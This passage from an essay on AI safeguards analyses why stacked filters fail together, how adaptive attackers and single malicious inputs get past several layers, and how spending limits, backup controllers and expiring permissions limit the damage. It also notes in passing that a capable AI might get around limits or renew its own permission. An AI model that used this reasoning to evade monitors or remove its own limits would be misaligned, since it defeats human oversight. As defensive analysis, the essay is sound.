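Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, studied the same problem in programs that separate teams write for the same task. Let *θ*(*x*) be the chance that a newly built filter misses attack *x*. If two teams work separately, the chance that both filters miss that attack is *θ*(*x*)². The joint miss rate is the average of this square over all attacks. The variance of any quantity is the average of its square minus the square of its average, so

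joint miss rate = (average of *θ*)² + variance of *θ*

The first term is the rate at which both filters would miss an attack if they failed independently. A variance can't be negative, so the filters can match that rate only if every attack is equally hard to stop. In each row below, a single filter misses 1% of randomly chosen attacks.

| How hard the attacks are to stop | Both filters miss a random attack | Both filters miss the hardest attack |
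|---|---|---|
| **All attacks:** 1% chance of a miss | 0.01% | 0.01% |
| **One in 10:** 10% chance; others never missed | 0.1% | 1% |
| **One in 50:** 50% chance; others never missed | 0.5% | 25% |
| **One in 100:** always missed; others never missed | 1% | 100% |

The last column shows the chance of success for an adversary who knows which attacks are hardest to catch, which is the square of the largest *θ*. With attacks like those in the third row, a builder would need 14 filters to bring that chance below 0.01%, rather than the two predicted by the independence calculation. In the bottom row, no number of filters would help.

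Filters that work on different principles can do better. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends the theory to programs that teams develop by different methods, replacing the variance with a covariance. The covariance is negative if attacks that are hard for one filter tend to be easy for the other, in which case a random attack is less likely to get past both than if the filters failed independently. Littlewood, Popov and Strigini caution in *Modelling software design diversity* that it is still difficult to work out exactly how reliable a particular combination is.

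Recent tests of AI filters include layers that missed the same attacks and layers with different weaknesses. Some attacks passed both filters in Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers because neither filter saw the whole exchange, and another layer of the same sort would have missed them too. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* describes two safeguards with opposite weaknesses, one better at resisting the first attack method and the other better at resisting the second. If their misses were independent within each method, the pair would let through about 2% of attempts by the first method and 1% by the second. That would be a large improvement on either safeguard alone, but the estimate covers only two attack methods, and the independence is a guess.

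Developers may also overestimate what a layer adds because of how they score it. Rando and colleagues point out that if a filter resembles the language model judging the test, the judge tends to miss the same harmful answers as the filter, so the defence can get a nearly perfect score.

An attacker can defeat two layers that have no flaw in common. The release notes for Lean (2026) describe a bug that could make its proof checker accept a false theorem. A separately written checker lacked that bug but had a different one, and a researcher showed that a single malicious proof could exploit both. Hardly any ordinary proof would trigger both bugs, so a test on ordinary proofs would have made the pair look extremely reliable.

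Layers still add work for an attacker who has to get past each one, but how much depends on the attacker. *When is defense in depth unhelpful?* argues that someone far more capable than the defenders may get through any number of weak layers with little extra effort, so a single very strong layer would be a better use of the money. Adaptive attackers beat most of the twelve published defences that Nasr and colleagues tested, which suggests that combining weak filters isn't enough to make a system strong.

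### Limiting the loss

The harm from a successful attack depends on what the system can do. Suppose an agent can spend at most £100 a day and an accountant checks its spending every week. It can waste at most £700 between checks, however the attacker got in. If a company runs 10,000 such agents and one attack works on all of them, the loss could reach £7 million, so the company also needs a limit on total spending.

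Limits like this protect less well against the release of information, since one answer may be enough to cause harm. A developer can try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by filtering its training data, although further training can put the knowledge back. Any limit works only while the system cannot remove it.

Another protection is a simple backup that takes over when something unexpected happens. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a control engineering design with two controllers. The advanced controller runs the system only while a verifier can show that a simpler, more cautious controller could still return the system to safety. The verifier has to look only a couple of steps ahead, which is far easier than proving that the advanced controller will always behave well. A monitor also compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to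 the cautious controller if they differ.

The monitor can work against an unfamiliar attack because it detects departures from normal behaviour rather than signs of a known attack. It would miss an attack whose effects look normal until it is too late. An attacker might also set off the monitor on purpose to force the system into its backup mode, which is serious if a hospital depends on the system.

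The means of repair needs protection too, as Viking 1's engineers learned when their update cut the radio link. An off switch that runs on the same computers as an AI system could be lost in the same way. Permission that expires is safer in this respect. Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal includes running a system for a fixed period, after which it shuts down or enters a safe mode unless the verifier approves it again. An ordinary off switch fails if nobody notices the problem or the signal doesn't arrive, but a system whose permission expires still stops in either case, provided that it can't renew the permission itself.

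### Whether safeguards could make things worse

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, argue that safeguards may increase the danger by postponing an inevitable failure until AI is more powerful. They compare AI to a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk to improve her grip. With the chalk she will climb higher before she falls, and may die instead of breaking a few bones, so it would be wrong to give it to her. They offer the argument as a puzzle, to make people who reject its conclusion decide which of four premises is false:

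1. AI will certainly suffer a serious failure, for example one that directly kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is at its first such failure, the worse the expected outcome.
3. Safeguards raise the expected power of AI at its first failure.
4. People should not do what they expect to make things worse.

Optimists deny that failure is certain, because safeguards might improve faster than the danger grows. Cappelen and colleagues reply that every safeguard depends on fallible people and equipment, which limits its reliability. They add that near-perfect safety requires increasingly precise control, which is not needed to cause damage. If AI strengthens both attack and defence, they argue, chance will eventually put attack ahead.

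A ceiling on reliability makes failure certain if people run the risk forever. But if the risk were 0.1% a year, the average wait for a failure would be 1,000 years, and the good that AI did in that time would matter. Failure would also not be certain if people stopped making AI more powerful, a possibility that Cappelen and colleagues leave for future work.

A different reply accepts that safeguards make the first failure worse but says that total harm matters more. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to attack a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, yet it is plainly right. They agree, but answer that an early AI disaster might prevent a later one, so AI disasters may not be a fixed series. Safeguards could also make AI seem safe, attract more money and bring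 the final catastrophe closer.

Whether safeguards help depends largely on whether a small disaster would prevent a large one. Suppose that without safeguards, a disaster that does 1 unit of harm is certain. With probability *q*, it frightens people into stopping for good, and otherwise a disaster that does 100 units of harm follows. The expected harm is 1 + 100 × (1 − *q*), or 81 if *q* is 20%. With safeguards, suppose the small disaster never happens and the large one happens with probability *f*, so the expected harm is 100 × *f*. If the large disaster is still certain, the safeguards make things worse, as Cappelen and colleagues argue. If they lower its probability below 81%, they make things better. The climber's case is clearer because a fall from four feet ends the climb, whereas AI developers have usually fixed the fault and continued from where they were.

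Few critics would reject the premise that people shouldn't do what they expect to make things worse. Some moral philosophers make exceptions, for instance for promises, but Cappelen and colleagues think relying on these exceptions to escape the argument would be a bit desperate.

The remaining reply is that people can limit the damage, so a failure of more powerful AI need not be worse. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough in the worst cases, since nobody can bring back the dead. They add that measures to limit the damage will also affect when failures happen, and that more variable timing can itself do harm. If damage grows with the square of time, a failure in year 10 does 100 units of damage. Equal chances of a failure in year 5 or year 15 give an expected damage of (25 + 225) ÷ 2, or 125 units, although the average date is the same.

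They make an exception for measures that make failures both less likely and less severe. With handles fixed to the rock, the climber would be less likely to fall, and could grab one if she did. She might climb higher and still be safer. A filter that blocks only familiar attacks is closer to the chalk, because it prevents small failures but does nothing to limit large ones. A spending limit is closer to the handles, at least until an AI system is capable enough to get around it.
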